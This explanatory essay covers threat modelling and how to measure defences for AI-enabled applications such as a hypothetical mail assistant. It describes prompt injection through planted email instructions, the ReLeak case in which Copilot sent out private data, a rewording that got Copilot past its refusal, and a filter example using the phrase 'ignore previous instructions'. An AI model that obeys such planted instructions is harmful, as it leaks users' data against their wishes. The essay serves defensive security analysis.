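# Threat modelling for AI-enabled applications and measuring the strength of defences

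## What is a threat model, and what does it mean for a defence to be strong?

Threat modelling means working out in advance who might attack a system, what they could achieve and what to do about it. The resulting threat model is a description of what needs protection, who might attack it, the attackers' goals, knowledge and capabilities, and the assumptions made. Microsoft employees did much of the early work on conventional software, from about 1999. Developers and researchers now also apply threat modelling to AI-enabled applications, which combine a machine-learning model with prompts, data sources, tools and permissions.

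The definition in the Threat Modeling Manifesto's *What is threat modeling?*, a short statement by fifteen practitioners and academics, is broad. It takes in any analysis of a representation of a system that brings out concerns about security and privacy. The signatories organise the work around four questions:

1. *What are we working on?* The team draws the system, often as a data flow diagram, which shows where information enters and where it goes.
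2. *What can go wrong?* The team lists threats, sometimes with the help of a mnemonic such as STRIDE.
3. *What are we going to do about it?* The team can reduce a risk, remove its cause, accept it or transfer it to someone else.
4. *Did we do a good enough job?* The team judges its own analysis.

The last question has the least settled meaning. Shostack (2024), in *Understanding The Four-Question Framework for Threat Modeling*, explains that it began as a largely mechanical check of whether there was a diagram and whether the team had found some threats. The Manifesto's signatories, including Shostack, later added the word "enough" with organisations new to threat modelling in mind. Shostack concedes that "good enough" is hard to assess.

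### A mail assistant and the basic terms

One example of an AI-enabled application is an assistant that reads a user's incoming mail, searches the user's files and can send replies. An existing product of this kind is Anthropic's Claude, which can send, reply to and forward messages in Gmail, according to Engadget's *Claude can help manage your email inbox*. By default it asks before sending, but the user can turn that off.

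The assistant is built around a large language model, a program that continues text. When the user asks for something, ordinary software around the model assembles a prompt from the developer's standing instructions, the user's request and whatever mail or files seem relevant. The data sources are the inbox, which anyone can add to, and the file store, which mainly the user and some colleagues can add to. The tools are functions the model can call to search the files, draft a message or send it. The assistant has the permissions of the user's own account, so the recipient of a reply cannot tell that the user did not write it. As a human check, the user presses a button before a message is sent.

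Microsoft's *Complete AI threat modeling* recommends mapping much the same parts, because AI systems often fail at the boundaries between components. This is in tension with Shostack's advice that each team should model the part it is working on, because wider views yield fewer findings that anyone can act on. The wider view seems worthwhile for the mail assistant. If one team analysed the file search and another the send function, neither would notice the path from a stranger's mail, through the user's files, to an outgoing message.

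The same model could also run in a plain writing aid, where the user pastes in text and the model has no access to an inbox, files or tools. If a pasted letter tells any AI that reads it to forward the user's invoices to an outside address, the worst likely result is an odd summary. In the mail assistant, the same sentence can set off a file search and a message to the attacker. *A Lifecycle and Application-Stack Survey of Large Language Model Vulnerabilities* (Hashemi Natanzi and Tang, 2026) draws the same contrast between a sealed-off chatbot and an agent that can write to a database. Because the writing aid and the mail assistant use the same model, a test of the model alone could not distinguish their risks.

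Security analysts describe such differences with a few terms, which NIST, the US standards institute, defines in its *Guide for Conducting Risk Assessments*. An asset is anything an organisation values, including its reputation. A threat is a circumstance or event that could do harm through an information system, and a vulnerability is a weakness that the source of a threat could exploit. Risk typically depends on how much harm an event would do and how likely it is.

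The mail assistant's assets include the user's files and reputation with correspondents. Microsoft would add less traditional assets, such as the correctness of the assistant's answers and the user's trust in them. One threat is that a stranger's email gets the assistant to send out a confidential contract. The vulnerability is the model's tendency to follow instructions wherever they appear. The approval button is a mitigation, or defence, which is a measure developers use to try to prevent an attack, make it harder or limit its damage. NIST defines *residual risk* as the portion of risk remaining after such measures. Here, it is largely the risk that a user who has already approved forty messages that day will approve the next without reading it.

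### Attacks on machine-learning models

Attacks that exploit machine learning have their own names. Most of the definitions below follow NIST's taxonomy, *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025). The examples are hypothetical.

| Attack | What the attacker does | Example with the mail assistant |
|---|---|---|
| Poisoning | Interferes with a model's training, by supplying malicious data or altering the training process | Corrupted training examples teach the model to rate mail from one company as safe |
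| Backdoor | Poisons the model so that a particular pattern in the input triggers behaviour the attacker chose | A rare phrase in a mail makes the model forward the whole thread |
| Evasion | Modifies an input to a finished model so that the model misclassifies it | Odd spellings carry a phishing mail past the model's fraud check |
| Model stealing (extraction) | Extracts details of a model's architecture or parameters | A competitor sends the assistant many queries in order to copy its model |
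| Membership inference | Determines whether a given record was in the training data | An outsider learns that the developer trained the model on a certain letter |
| Jailbreak | As the user, gets the model to produce what its developer meant it to refuse | The user coaxes it into drafting a blackmail letter |
| Prompt injection | As a third party, plants instructions in text that the model reads, so that it acts against its user's wishes | A stranger's mail tells the assistant to send over the user's invoices |

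Sources define jailbreaking and prompt injection differently. Vassilev and colleagues define prompt injection as any attack that exploits the joining of untrusted input to a more trusted party's prompt. They call it direct when the user is the attacker and indirect when the instructions arrive through outside material. Hashemi Natanzi and Tang accept that jailbreaking can be a subclass of prompt injection, or one of its goals. The narrower usage in the table is useful because it distinguishes the victims, since a jailbreak defeats the developer's intentions and a prompt injection defeats the user's.

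Prompt injection looks like a familiar software flaw but differs from it in the respect that matters most for defence. In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, David C, a technical director at the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), compares it with SQL injection, an old attack on databases. If a website pastes a visitor's input straight into a database command, the visitor can type in commands of their own. Parameterised queries prevent this by sending the command and the input separately, so the database engine never interprets the input as a command, whatever it contains.

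A language model has no such separation between instructions and data. The application joins the developer's instructions, the user's request and the stranger's mail into one sequence of tokens, which are words or fragments of words, and the model predicts the next token from the whole sequence. The developer can put markers around the mail to label it as data, but the markers are also tokens, and nothing in the model enforces them. Developers can also train a model to prioritise their own instructions, or run a detector over incoming text. In David C's view, all of these try to add a distinction that the technology inherently lacks. They can make an attack less likely to work, but there is "a good chance" that no one will ever fix the vulnerability as parameterised queries fixed SQL injection. The resulting advice is to treat the model as permanently open to manipulation, ask what an attacker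 could do with direct access to its tools, and restrict the tools accordingly. If the remaining risk is intolerable, a language model may be the wrong choice.

### Severity, likelihood and strength

An attack's severity, its likelihood, and a defence's effect on either are separate quantities. Two cases from late 2026 show that severity and likelihood do not always rise together.

In the first, researchers at Cato AI Labs disclosed three flaws in Microsoft's Copilot assistant under the name ReLeak. An attacker could hide instructions in an email, and when the user asked Copilot to deal with the inbox, Copilot would collect private data and send it out with almost no further action by the user. The flaws were severe, but TechRadar's *Hackers build zero-click attacks in Microsoft Copilot* (2026) reports that the researchers found no evidence that anyone had used them in a real attack, and that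 Microsoft has patched them.

The other case is milder and actually happened. In October the security company Barracuda described phishing emails that contained hidden instructions for mail assistants, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Attackers Hide AI Prompt Injections Inside Phishing Emails*. The instructions could make an assistant present the email as legitimate or urgent, but a person still had to fall for it. So criminals do try prompt injection by email, but Barracuda did not give the size of the campaign, so we don't know how likely the attack is for any particular user.

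NIST divides likelihood further, into the chance that someone starts an attack and the chance that the attack, once started, does harm, with the first always tied to a stated period. Its guide prescribes no formula for combining the factors. The simplest is a product:

expected harm = attempts in the period × chance that an attempt succeeds × harm per success

In an invented example, 200 hostile mails reach the assistant each year, 5% of them succeed, and each success costs the user €1,000. The expected harm is €10,000 a year. A filter that cuts the success rate to 1% reduces this to €2,000, and so does a limit that holds the damage from each success to €200. If the number of hostile mails then rises tenfold, the expected harm with the filter in place is €20,000, twice the original figure without it. The risk has risen because there are more attacks, but the filter is as strong as before,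 since it still stops four out of five attacks that would otherwise have succeeded.

The strength of a mitigation is how much it reduces a stated attacker's chance of success or increases the resources that attacker needs. A damage limit also fits this definition, provided the attacker's goal is stated precisely, because the limit can make a €1,000 theft impossible while leaving a €200 theft as easy as before.

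The example treats the 5% and the 1% as fixed, but they depend on who is sending the mail. Attackers also respond to defences by waiting, picking another target, using more resources or changing their method, which NIST calls threat shifting.

Suppose the filter blocks every email that contains the phrase "ignore previous instructions". It may stop nearly everything from a spammer who pastes a published attack into a million messages, but it will stop very little from someone willing to rephrase, and there are unlimited ways to do that. Copilot rejected a direct instruction from Cato's researchers but complied after a modest rewording that presented it as a routine business requirement.

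With the approval button, by contrast, the wording of the attack hardly matters if the user reads every outgoing message carefully. But the button only covers outgoing mail. It doesn't stop an attacker who wants the user to believe a false summary, since that attacker doesn't need to send anything. It also wouldn't have stopped one of the ReLeak attacks, in which the data left inside the address of an image that Microsoft Teams tried to fetch.

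A stricter rule is that a model reading someone's text should have only that person's privileges. David C takes this rule from an online exchange between the programmers Simon Willison and Baibhav Bista. It would stop the assistant from searching files or sending mail while a stranger's message was in its prompt, however the message was worded, but would also make the assistant much less useful. The rule would still depend on identifying the sender correctly. In Barracuda's sample, the "From" and "To" fields showed the same mailbox, so an application that relied on the sender's address would have given that message the user's privileges.

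It therefore makes little sense to rank the three defences as weak, medium and strong, because the strength of each depends on who the attacker is, what their goal is and how much access they have. That access can range from sending mail blind to inspecting the model's parameters. A claim that a defence is strong can't be checked unless it specifies the attacker, their goal and their access.

### When is an analysis ad hoc?

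Analysts mostly use judgement to choose the attackers and estimate the numbers. The Threat Modeling Manifesto allows for craft as well as science, so relying on judgement is not a fault in itself. An analysis is ad hoc if other analysts could not repeat it, if it has no test of completeness, or if nobody checks it against outcomes.

NIST calls the first property reproducibility, the ability of different experts to reach the same results from the same data. In the same guide, repeatability means that a later assessment can be compared with an earlier one. The Manifesto also favours reproducibility and warns against depending on the special gifts of a "hero threat modeler". To make assessments reproducible, NIST recommends writing down the risk factors, the scales and the reason for each value. However, its guide sets no requirements for method or rigour, and it cautions that risk assessments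 are often imprecise and reflect the skills of whoever carries them out. Reproducibility can be tested for the mail assistant by giving two analysts the same diagram, keeping them apart, and comparing their lists of threats and their ratings.

Two analysts who share a checklist will agree with each other, but both will miss whatever it omits, so they need a criterion for when the search is finished. Published lists do not supply one, because an analyst can work through a whole list without covering the system. Vassilev and colleagues say their terms are a starting point and not an exhaustive set. The NCSC has its own taxonomy of seven classes, including attacks on the hardware that runs a model, according to Digital Watch's *UK NCSC publishes framework on adversarial attacks against AI systems*.

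A checkable criterion for a threat model's completeness might require an entry for every pairing of a data source with a tool. The mail assistant has two sources and three tools, so its table has six cells, and an empty one is easy to spot. The table can still miss threats if the list of sources and tools is incomplete. For example, it leaves out an image fetch by a neighbouring service unless somebody has listed that fetch as something the application can do.

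Outcomes are the hardest of the three to measure. Shostack suggests watching, over the long term, whether penetration tests (attacks by hired testers), bug bounties (rewards to outsiders who report flaws) and incident reports turn up fewer or less serious problems. This takes far more work than checking whether a diagram exists. AI adds a further difficulty, according to an opinion piece in Infosecurity Magazine, because a model's behaviour varies from one trial to the next, so testers can offer only statistical assurance, with wide uncertainty. A year without incidents is also ambiguous. It may mean that the defences are strong, that nobody attacked, or that nobody kept the logs that would have revealed an attack. ReLeak is limited as evidence for the same reason. It confirmed that such a leak is severe, but the leak may still have been unlikely.

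## How do researchers specify what an attacker wants, knows and can do?

Researchers usually describe an attacker by its goals, knowledge and capabilities. This scheme grew out of work on spam filters. *Wild Patterns* (Biggio and Roli, 2017) dates the study of attacks on machine learning to 2004, when Dalvi and colleagues, soon followed by Lowd and Meek, showed that a few careful changes to a spam email could get it past a simple filter and leave it readable.

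### From spam filters to a common scheme

*The security of machine learning* (Barreno, Nelson and colleagues, 2010) extends a taxonomy that Barreno first published with others in 2006. It sorts attacks along three axes with two options each, which gives eight classes. An attack is *causative* if it poisons the training data, or *exploratory* if it exploits mistakes that the trained classifier already makes. It is an *integrity* attack if it gets something harmful through, or an *availability* attack if it gets harmless things blocked. It is *targeted* if it concerns one particular message, or *indiscriminate* if it can succeed with any of many messages.

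One of their examples is a causative integrity attack on a filter that counts words and ignores their order. A spammer who plans to send the pitch "What watch do you want? Really, buy it now!" first sends a harmless message, "Watch what you buy now! Do you really want it?" If the filter retrains on the harmless message before the campaign starts, it learns that those words are safe and can let the pitch through. An unscrupulous merchant may want the opposite error, where a security system blocks a competitor's customers. Barreno and colleagues therefore weight each error according to the attacker's goal. A defender can learn little about a targeted attack from a filter's overall error rate, because nearly all the weight falls on one message.

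Biggio and Roli kept this structure and divided the attacker's knowledge into knowledge of the training data, the features (the properties of an input that the classifier measures), the learning algorithm and the trained parameters. An attacker who lacks the parameters can often collect similar data, train a surrogate classifier and test attacks on it. They also doubt that anyone attacks with no knowledge at all. For example, someone who hides a virus by adding code that never runs must at least know that the detector inspects the program's code, because the trick doesn't work against a detector that monitors what the program does.

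They also cleared up an ambiguity in the word "targeted", which some papers use for an attack on a particular victim and others for an attack that aims at a particular wrong answer. An attack can easily be targeted in one sense but not the other. For example, a spammer may want one named person to receive a message, or may want any message classed as "from your bank".

Carlini, Athalye and colleagues (2019), in *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness*, treated the threat model as part of the defence. They argue that without one, a claim of robustness is either impossible to refute by experiment or easily refuted by letting the attacker rewrite the model's parameters, which defeats any defence inside the model. *Benchmarking Adversarial Robustness* (2019) adopted the same three headings, the attacker's goals, knowledge and capabilities, later that year. *Physical AI* (2026), a survey of AI that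 acts in the physical world, applies them to robots and warns against comparing success rates across threat models. A hidden backdoor that triggers a chosen action and a printed patch that makes a robot worse at its task are different risks, even if both succeed 80% of the time.

### The set of allowed changes

For evasion attacks, researchers can write the whole scheme as one line of mathematics. Let *x* be an input such as a photograph, *y* its correct label, *f* the model, and *L* the loss, a number that rises as the model's answer gets worse. The attacker picks a change *d* from a set *S* of allowed changes:

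choose *d* in *S* to maximise *L*(*f*(*x* + *d*), *y*)

*S* most often contains every change of size at most ε (epsilon). Researchers measure size in several ways, and a common measure for images is the largest change to any single pixel. If brightness runs from 0 to 255 and ε is 8, for example, the attacker may make every pixel up to eight levels lighter or darker.

The quantity to maximise represents the attacker's goal. An attacker who wants one specific wrong answer would instead minimise the loss for that answer. The set *S* represents what the attacker can do, and their knowledge determines how they can search it. An attacker who knows the model's parameters can calculate which way to change each pixel, while one who doesn't has to try changes and watch the output.

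Averaging the worst-case loss over many inputs gives a score for the model. Another common score is the average size of the smallest change to an input that produces an error.

This precision let researchers settle disputes about defences. If a defence is claimed to resist changes up to a size of 1.5, an attack that needs a change of 1.6 does not break it. Carlini and colleagues apply this rule even to attackers who find a different kind of flaw, which they consider useful research but not a break.

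It also lets researchers vary the attacker's strength. Biggio and Roli sketch two hypothetical classifiers, one of which is more accurate when nobody attacks but less accurate once the allowed change passes a certain size, so which is better depends on ε. Because a larger *S* contains every option in a smaller one, a stronger attacker should never do worse. If a paper reports that one does, the test is probably at fault. Gilmer, Adams and colleagues (2018) call this warning sign hardness inversion in *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research*.

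Maximising over *S* can also reveal failures that random testing would miss. Carlini and colleagues consider a system that fails once in a billion random cases. A million random tests would have slightly less than a 0.1% chance of finding the failure, whereas an attacker would search for it deliberately.

Testers can rarely compute the true maximum. Instead, they run a search algorithm that finds a bad change, but perhaps not the worst one, so the published score tends to overstate the defence's strength. Gilmer and colleagues count 18 proposed defences that follow-up work found to be weaker than first reported.

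### Attackers who do not make small changes

Gilmer and colleagues objected more basically that the mathematics described an attacker nobody had seen in practice. They found well over fifty defence papers that assumed the attacker starts with a randomly chosen input and can change it only slightly. They looked for a real product whose attackers would have to keep their changes undetectable, but found no compelling example.

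The usual motivating example was a stop sign, subtly altered so that a self-driving car misreads it. Gilmer and colleagues point out that an attacker could simply knock the sign over. Knocking it over takes no knowledge of machine learning and works in any light and from any angle. Signs also get knocked over by accident, so the car has to cope with missing signs anyway.

In their view, the important question is what the attacker has to preserve. Someone illegally streaming a boxing match must keep it watchable, but the viewers want the pirate to succeed and will tolerate obvious cropping. A spammer can write a message from scratch so long as it delivers the advertisement. A group trying to get past face recognition and a human guard can use any disguise that doesn't arouse suspicion. A thief unlocking a stolen phone has no such limits, because nobody is watching. None of these attackers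 cares about ε, which is also a poor measure of what people notice. Shifting a photograph sideways by one pixel is almost invisible, yet for most images it is a large change by that measure.

Ian Goodfellow co-wrote both this critique and the paper by Carlini and colleagues a few months later, which accepts that the small-change threat model is "highly limited". Carlini and colleagues still justify using it because an AI model that fails against small changes will almost certainly fail against attackers with more freedom too. The small-change test is therefore a good way to reject a defence, but passing it is little evidence of how the defence would perform against attackers who can do more.

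The mail assistant does not fit the small-change model, because the stranger has no original email to alter. *S* is therefore every message that the mail server will deliver. For language models, then, the description of the attacker depends mostly on access and resources.

### Access levels and missing budgets

Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025), in *The Attacker Moves Second*, distinguish three levels of access to a language model:

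- **Full parameters (white-box).** The attacker can inspect the model's architecture, parameters and internal states, and calculate how a change to the input would affect the output.
- **Output scores (black-box).** The attacker can send any input and sees the probabilities, or similar scores, that the model gives to possible next tokens.
- **Generated text only (black-box).** The attacker can send any input but sees only the finished answer.

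Scores help an attacker because they show partial progress. If the attacker changes one word and the model still refuses, the text alone looks like another failure. But the scores may show that the refusal has become less likely, in which case the attacker keeps the new word and tries another change.

The stranger who writes to the mail assistant seems to have less access than any of these levels provides, since they cannot query the user's assistant or see its summaries. *Adversarial Alignment for LLMs Requires Simpler, Reproducible, and More Measurable Objectives* (2025) includes such a level, called "no-box", for attackers with neither knowledge nor direct access. But if the product is on general sale, the stranger can open an account, send mail to it and see how the assistant responds. That gives them text-only access to a close copy of the target, much like Biggio and Roli's surrogate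 classifier. If the vendor built the assistant on a model with public parameters, the stranger may also have white-box access to its main component.

An access level also doesn't specify how much the attacker can use that access. Papers often omit the number of attempts, computing power, money and time available to the attacker, although the position paper on adversarial alignment counts computational effort as part of an attacker's capability. Nasr and colleagues report that GCG, a well-known automated attack, takes 500 steps of 512 queries each, or 256,000 queries in total, to find a suffix of only 20 tokens. An attacker running GCG on their own copy of a model would pay for the computing time, while one attacking a live mail assistant would have to send about 256,000 emails to the same person.

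Attacks on ordinary internet services are getting cheaper to attempt. Infosecurity Magazine's *NCSC Shares Guidance to Tackle Agentic Threat From ARTEX-Like Tools* describes the NCSC's November 2026 advice on AI agents that probe networks automatically and at low cost. The NCSC recommends limiting the rate of requests and using decoys that use up an agent's time and "attempt budget". These agents mostly look for leaked passwords and misconfigured services, so they are not direct evidence about prompt injection. Still, they make it harder to justify assuming that an attacker will give up after a few tries.

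### Should the attacker know the defence?

An attacker's knowledge of the defence is separate from their access to the model. An attacker may have all of the model's parameters but not know that a filter screens the model's inputs. Another may have read the filter's published design but see only the model's text output.

Kerckhoffs's principle, from an 1883 work on cryptography, is that a system should stay secure even if the attacker knows everything about how it works except a small secret, such as an encryption key. Carlini and colleagues say that the defender must be able to replace this secret easily if it leaks, and that an attacker must not be able to extract it by querying the system.

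Suppose the mail assistant puts a new random marker around each incoming email. The marker meets both conditions because the stranger has to write the email before the marker exists, although the model may still follow instructions in the email. A fixed password in the developer's standing instructions fails the second condition because users can sometimes get a model to reveal those instructions.

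The NCSC's *Principles for the security of machine learning* include minimising an adversary's knowledge. This seems to conflict with assuming that the attacker knows the defence, but the two are compatible if secrecy is treated only as extra protection. Hiding the filter's design may slow an attacker down, but one leak removes that protection for every customer at once, so an evaluation should not depend on the design staying secret.

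Carlini and colleagues say that passing a test against an attacker who doesn't know the defence exists is a bare minimum. Carlini and Wagner used such an attacker in a 2017 paper to show that some defences failed even against this attacker. They now regret not making that purpose explicit, and ask other researchers not to cite the paper in support of such tests.

The order of moves matters for the same reason. If the attacker commits first, the defender can collect examples of the attack and train a detector on them. If the defender commits first, the attacker can shape each message around the detector, leaving no fixed pattern to learn. Gilmer and colleagues think that clearer rules on this point might have prevented some of the repeated publishing and breaking of detectors.

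Researchers also have reasons to assume that an attacker has ample resources. Barreno and colleagues would rather overestimate an attacker than underestimate one. Nasr and colleagues allow the attacker a large amount of computing power because they want to find out whether a defence works at all, not how hard it is to break. They would still accept a defence that relies on computational difficulty, as encryption does, but not one that a cluster of graphics processors can overcome in 24 hours. A defence that withstands a white-box attacker will also withstand a black-box one, but not necessarily the reverse.

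But a very strong attacker may defeat every defence on the list, which doesn't help anyone choose between them. Gilmer and colleagues note that companies often deploy malware classifiers expecting that a motivated attacker could fool them. The classifiers still catch known malware from unsophisticated attackers and help send suspicious files to the right expert.

A reasonable compromise is to assume that the attacker knows a lot about the system, but to specify how many attempts they can make. Once someone has published an attack that works on every copy of a product, later attackers can use it without repeating the research or computing behind it. Each attempt against a live target still has to reach that target, and the defender can count and limit those attempts.

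### What the official taxonomies classify

NIST's taxonomy, by Vassilev and colleagues, builds directly on this research. It classifies attacks by the type of AI system, the stage of its life cycle, and the attacker's goals, capabilities and knowledge. Barreno and colleagues considered two goals, violating integrity and violating availability. Biggio and Roli also included violating privacy, and Vassilev and colleagues add misuse for generative AI, which is the aim of a jailbreak.

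For generative AI, they list four capabilities: control of training data, control of the model, query access, and *resource control*, which means the ability to change documents or web pages that the model will read while running. The stranger's email is an example of resource control. Restricting who can query the assistant does not stop this kind of attacker, who doesn't need to query it.

The NCSC's paper links its seven classes of attack to eight possible goals, according to Digital Watch. The goals include reconnaissance, wasting resources, evading detection and gaining wider access to a system. Some of these are steps towards harm, whereas NIST's categories are based on the property that an attack damages. An analyst could use NIST's list to identify what an attack on the mail assistant could damage, and the NCSC's to identify what an intruder might do first.

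Neither classification measures strength, so an analyst still has to supply the amounts. "Resource control", for example, covers both a person with one email address and a gang with a million. Vassilev and colleagues do not recommend an acceptable level of risk, because that depends on the application, and they say that many mitigations were adopted because they appear to work. The NCSC states that its *Machine learning principles* are not a framework for grading a system.

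### A specification for the mail assistant

Here is a full specification of one attacker, a stranger who can only send mail. The figures are invented, but a real specification would need figures in the same places.

| Item | Specification |
|---|---|
| Goal | A confidential contract from the user's files reaches an address that the attacker can read |
| Victim | One particular user |
| Access | Can send mail to the user; cannot query the user's assistant or see its summaries |
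| Allowed inputs | Any message the mail server delivers, including text invisible to the user; it need not look innocent |
| Knowledge | How the product and all its defences work, but not the contents of the user's files or any freshly generated random marker |
| Rehearsal | Tests on the attacker's own account with the same product |
| Attempts | 20 emails to the user within 30 days |
| Resources | €5,000 and one skilled person for a month |
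| Order of moves | The attacker studies the finished defences first and can revise the message after each failure |
| Out of reach | The user's password, colleagues' accounts, the file store, the model's training and the vendor's servers |
| Assumption about the user | Keeps the approval button switched on, but does not read every message closely |

If each email has a 0.1% chance of success and the attempts are independent, 20 emails to one particular user give the attacker about a 2% chance of getting the contract. If the attacker can instead target any of 100 users, with 20 emails to each, the 2,000 attempts give about an 86% chance of at least one success. A limit of 20 emails per mailbox does not prevent this, since no mailbox receives more than 20. A useful defence would operate across the whole service, for example by detecting similar messages arriving in many mailboxes.

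Giving the attacker more access can make some defences ineffective. If the attacker can also put a document in a folder that the user shares with colleagues, the filter on incoming mail doesn't check the planted instructions. A rule that blocks file searches while a stranger's email is in the prompt doesn't help either, because the user may ask for a summary of the folder when no such email is there. The defence then has to restrict where data can go, for instance by letting the assistant send files only to listed addresses.

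The line on allowed inputs matters if the user reads each email before asking the assistant to deal with it. The attacker's message must then look innocent, so a mail program that reveals hidden text is a useful defence. Such a program gives very little protection under the original specification, because the assistant may process an email that the user has never opened.

Finally, suppose the vendor sells only to companies it has vetted, so the stranger cannot get an account to test emails on. Each of the 20 emails is now untested, and the stranger learns nothing from a failed one unless the assistant replies. A filter that looks for suspicious wording becomes more useful, because the attacker can no longer rephrase the message in private until it passes. That benefit lasts until somebody with an account shares a message that works.

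## Do the attackers assumed in research match those that real applications face?

A precise threat model can still describe an attacker that few applications face. One way to check is to ask the people who build machine-learning systems how much access they give outsiders.

### How much access do outsiders have?

*Towards More Practical Threat Models in Artificial Intelligence Security* (Grosse, Bieringer and colleagues, 2023) compares survey answers from 271 practitioners with the access that published papers assume for six kinds of attack, including poisoning, evasion and model stealing. The researchers recruited the practitioners between April and July 2023 through social media, professional Slack groups and personal contacts. Each filled in an anonymous questionnaire about one AI project.

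In the most common arrangement, which 32.8% of respondents reported, any outsider could send inputs to the model and see its outputs. Another 25.1% gave outsiders no access to the training data, inputs, parameters or outputs. A separate 25.1% left at least one of these questions blank. Excluding them, the first two shares rise to about 44% and 33%.

White-box evasion requires an attacker to inspect a model's parameters and submit inputs to it. Only 11 participants (4.1%) let outsiders do both. When Grosse and colleagues dropped the requirement to see the parameters, the share rose to 34.6%.

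The number of queries that outsiders could make was also a poor match for the research:

| Queries an outsider can make | Practitioners | Black-box evasion papers needing this many | Model-stealing papers needing this many |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 36.5% | – | – |
| Fewer than 100 | 15.5% | 2 | 5 |
| 100 to 1,000 | 4.8% | 8 | 9 |
| 1,000 to 100,000 | 7.4% | 1 | 16 |
| More than 100,000 | 1.1% | 0 | 10 |
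| Unlimited | 15.6% | – | – |
| No answer | 19.1% | – | – |

Companies tended to allow either very few queries or unlimited queries, while most of the attacks needed a number in between. The attacks are still relevant, because one that needs 500 queries also works where queries are unlimited. But a cap of 100 queries would rule out the attacks in nine of the eleven evasion papers, at least until the attacker opens more accounts.

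Poisoning research assumes a powerful attacker too. Of 16 poisoning papers, 13 altered 10 to 30% of the training data and the other three altered more. Grosse and colleagues used the share of training data that came from public sources as a measure of how much an attacker could alter. They estimate that fewer than 10.7% of participants took 10 to 30% of their data from public sources. Another 30.3% used no public data, and 20.4% used some but less than 10%. Up to 30.3% used more than 30%, so an attacker who needed to alter a tenth of their data could in principle do so through public sources. But no attacker controls all the public pages that a company collects, so this measure probably overstates what a poisoner can do.

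Two details make the low white-box figure less reassuring. Grosse and colleagues used "outsiders" to mean the general public and counted clients as insiders, along with employees, although a client can also be an attacker. Also, 48.1% of participants fine-tuned a model from a third party. If the original model is public, an attacker can inspect it and practise attacks on it without seeing the fine-tuned version.

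The answers are self-reported, the sample leans towards Europe, and Grosse and colleagues put the margin of error at about six percentage points. The main limitation for language-model applications is that the researchers did not give the questionnaire to people who said they worked only with services such as ChatGPT, so a developer who built the mail assistant on a rented model might never have seen it. Recruitment also ended in July 2023, before most of today's agents existed.

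The stranger who writes to the mail assistant can submit inputs but not see the outputs. Only 7.4% of participants reported that pattern of access. It is probably much more common among assistants that read mail or web pages, since they are built to read other people's text. Grosse and colleagues also found no significant correlation between participants' knowledge of AI security and the access they gave to the model, and suggest that the business model or the application may determine access instead.

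### What attackers were seen doing

In *Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients*, Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues (2023) looked for evidence of what attackers actually do, not just what their access would allow. A white-box attacker can use a gradient to work out how each small change to an input would change the model's output. The paper grew out of a 2022 research seminar where people from industry kept saying that "real attackers guess".

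Apruzzese and colleagues searched the AI Incident Database, a public collection of reported harms, and found no real incident that involved adversarial examples or gradients. They also obtained data from a security company that uses a deep-learning detector to find phishing websites. In July 2022 the detector was unsure about some 9,000 pages, which experts had to sort by hand. The vast majority were unlike anything in the training data. In a small subset of the rest, the researchers found decades-old evasion techniques.

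This is good evidence that low-effort tricks work against a modern detector, but weaker evidence that nobody uses tricks that take more effort, because the sample contained only pages that the detector had classified with low confidence. An attacker who had optimised a page well could have made the detector classify it as harmless with high confidence, and the experts would never have seen it.

Second, the paper argues that attackers face a whole system. Facebook's spam detection, which Apruzzese and colleagues describe, has several layers that mix machine learning with other techniques. The first layers block attacks at scale, including those that rely on many queries, and few events reach the deep-learning model at the bottom. An attack that succeeds against the model in a laboratory may therefore never reach it in production. The system's response is also delayed and reflects several layers,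 so a spammer can't easily tell how the model classified a message.

The third argument concerns the money and labour an attack requires. Apruzzese and colleagues reviewed 88 papers on attacks against machine learning from leading security conferences between 2019 and 2021. Only three gave a cost in money, and none counted human labour. Most attack papers count queries instead, which can mislead as a measure of effort. In a 2021 contest to get phishing pages past a detector, the winning team used 320 queries but was the last to submit, while the third-placed team used 608 and was the first. Both teams relied only on their own expertise.

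An attacker will choose the cheapest method that works, so Apruzzese and colleagues want threat models to include costs, and they see value in defences that stop only attackers with limited knowledge. Carlini and colleagues, by contrast, treat success against an attacker who doesn't know about the defence as a bare minimum. Although Apruzzese and colleagues titled their paper "Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients", they end their presentation by asking whether real attackers do, and answer, "We cannot prove it (yet)."

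*A No-Defense Defense Against Gradient-Based Adversarial Attacks on ML-NIDS* (2026) applies the same argument to systems that detect intrusions into computer networks. Outsiders cannot see the gradients of such a system, and it is not designed for them to query. The properties it measures also constrain one another, which limits what an attacker can change. The paper concludes that most defences against gradient attacks have large drawbacks and little benefit in this field.

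### The case for assuming the worst

One reply is that attackers don't need gradients. *Evaluating the Robustness of a Production Malware Detection System* (2025) describes an attacker who makes random changes to a file, keeps whichever works best and repeats. The authors assume that the attacker otherwise follows the same strategy as GCG, the automated attack that uses gradients to choose promising changes. On this view, gradients help testers find weaknesses faster, but an attacker could also find them by repeated guessing. This does not apply to every attacker, because guessing requires measuring the result of each attempt, which would be difficult for a spammer facing Facebook's delayed response.

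A second reply is that a defence must withstand attacks nobody has developed yet as well as existing ones, as *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (2018) argues. The paper examines nine defences accepted at a machine-learning conference in 2018 and circumvents seven. Those seven made standard gradient attacks fail without removing the underlying weakness, so a defender who had prepared only for known attacks would have had no warning that a different method could succeed.

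Observations of attackers also go out of date when attacks become easier. Anthropic's *Threat intelligence report* (2026) describes criminals and other groups who used its Claude models between December 2025 and August 2026, and argues that AI lets attackers work faster and on more targets with fewer resources. This claim is about intrusions in general, so it applies only indirectly to gradient attacks. Still, an attack that took too much effort for a phishing gang in 2022 may be practical for one now.

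Both sides can be right, because worst-case tests show whether a defence can be broken, while evidence about real attackers helps developers decide what to fix first. If any stranger can extract a contract from the mail assistant with a plainly worded email, the developer should fix that before worrying about attackers who have the model's parameters. But that fix wouldn't show that the assistant resists skilled attackers.

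### What incident reports can and cannot show

Incidents from the past year or so give some idea of who attacks language-model applications. The phishing emails that Barracuda found came from outsiders who needed an email address but no access to the model. ReLeak was the work of researchers, so it isn't evidence of who attacks these applications.

The groups in Anthropic's threat report are a different type of attacker, because they used the model themselves to target victims elsewhere. They had only black-box access, since Claude's parameters are not public. Neither type resembles the attacker who makes tiny changes to a photograph.

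Older evidence also points towards ordinary methods. Grosse, Bieringer and colleagues (2022) surveyed 139 practitioners for *Machine Learning Security in Industry* and found that some had experienced evasion or poisoning. But participants seemed to worry more about conventional problems, such as weak access control and stolen computing resources.

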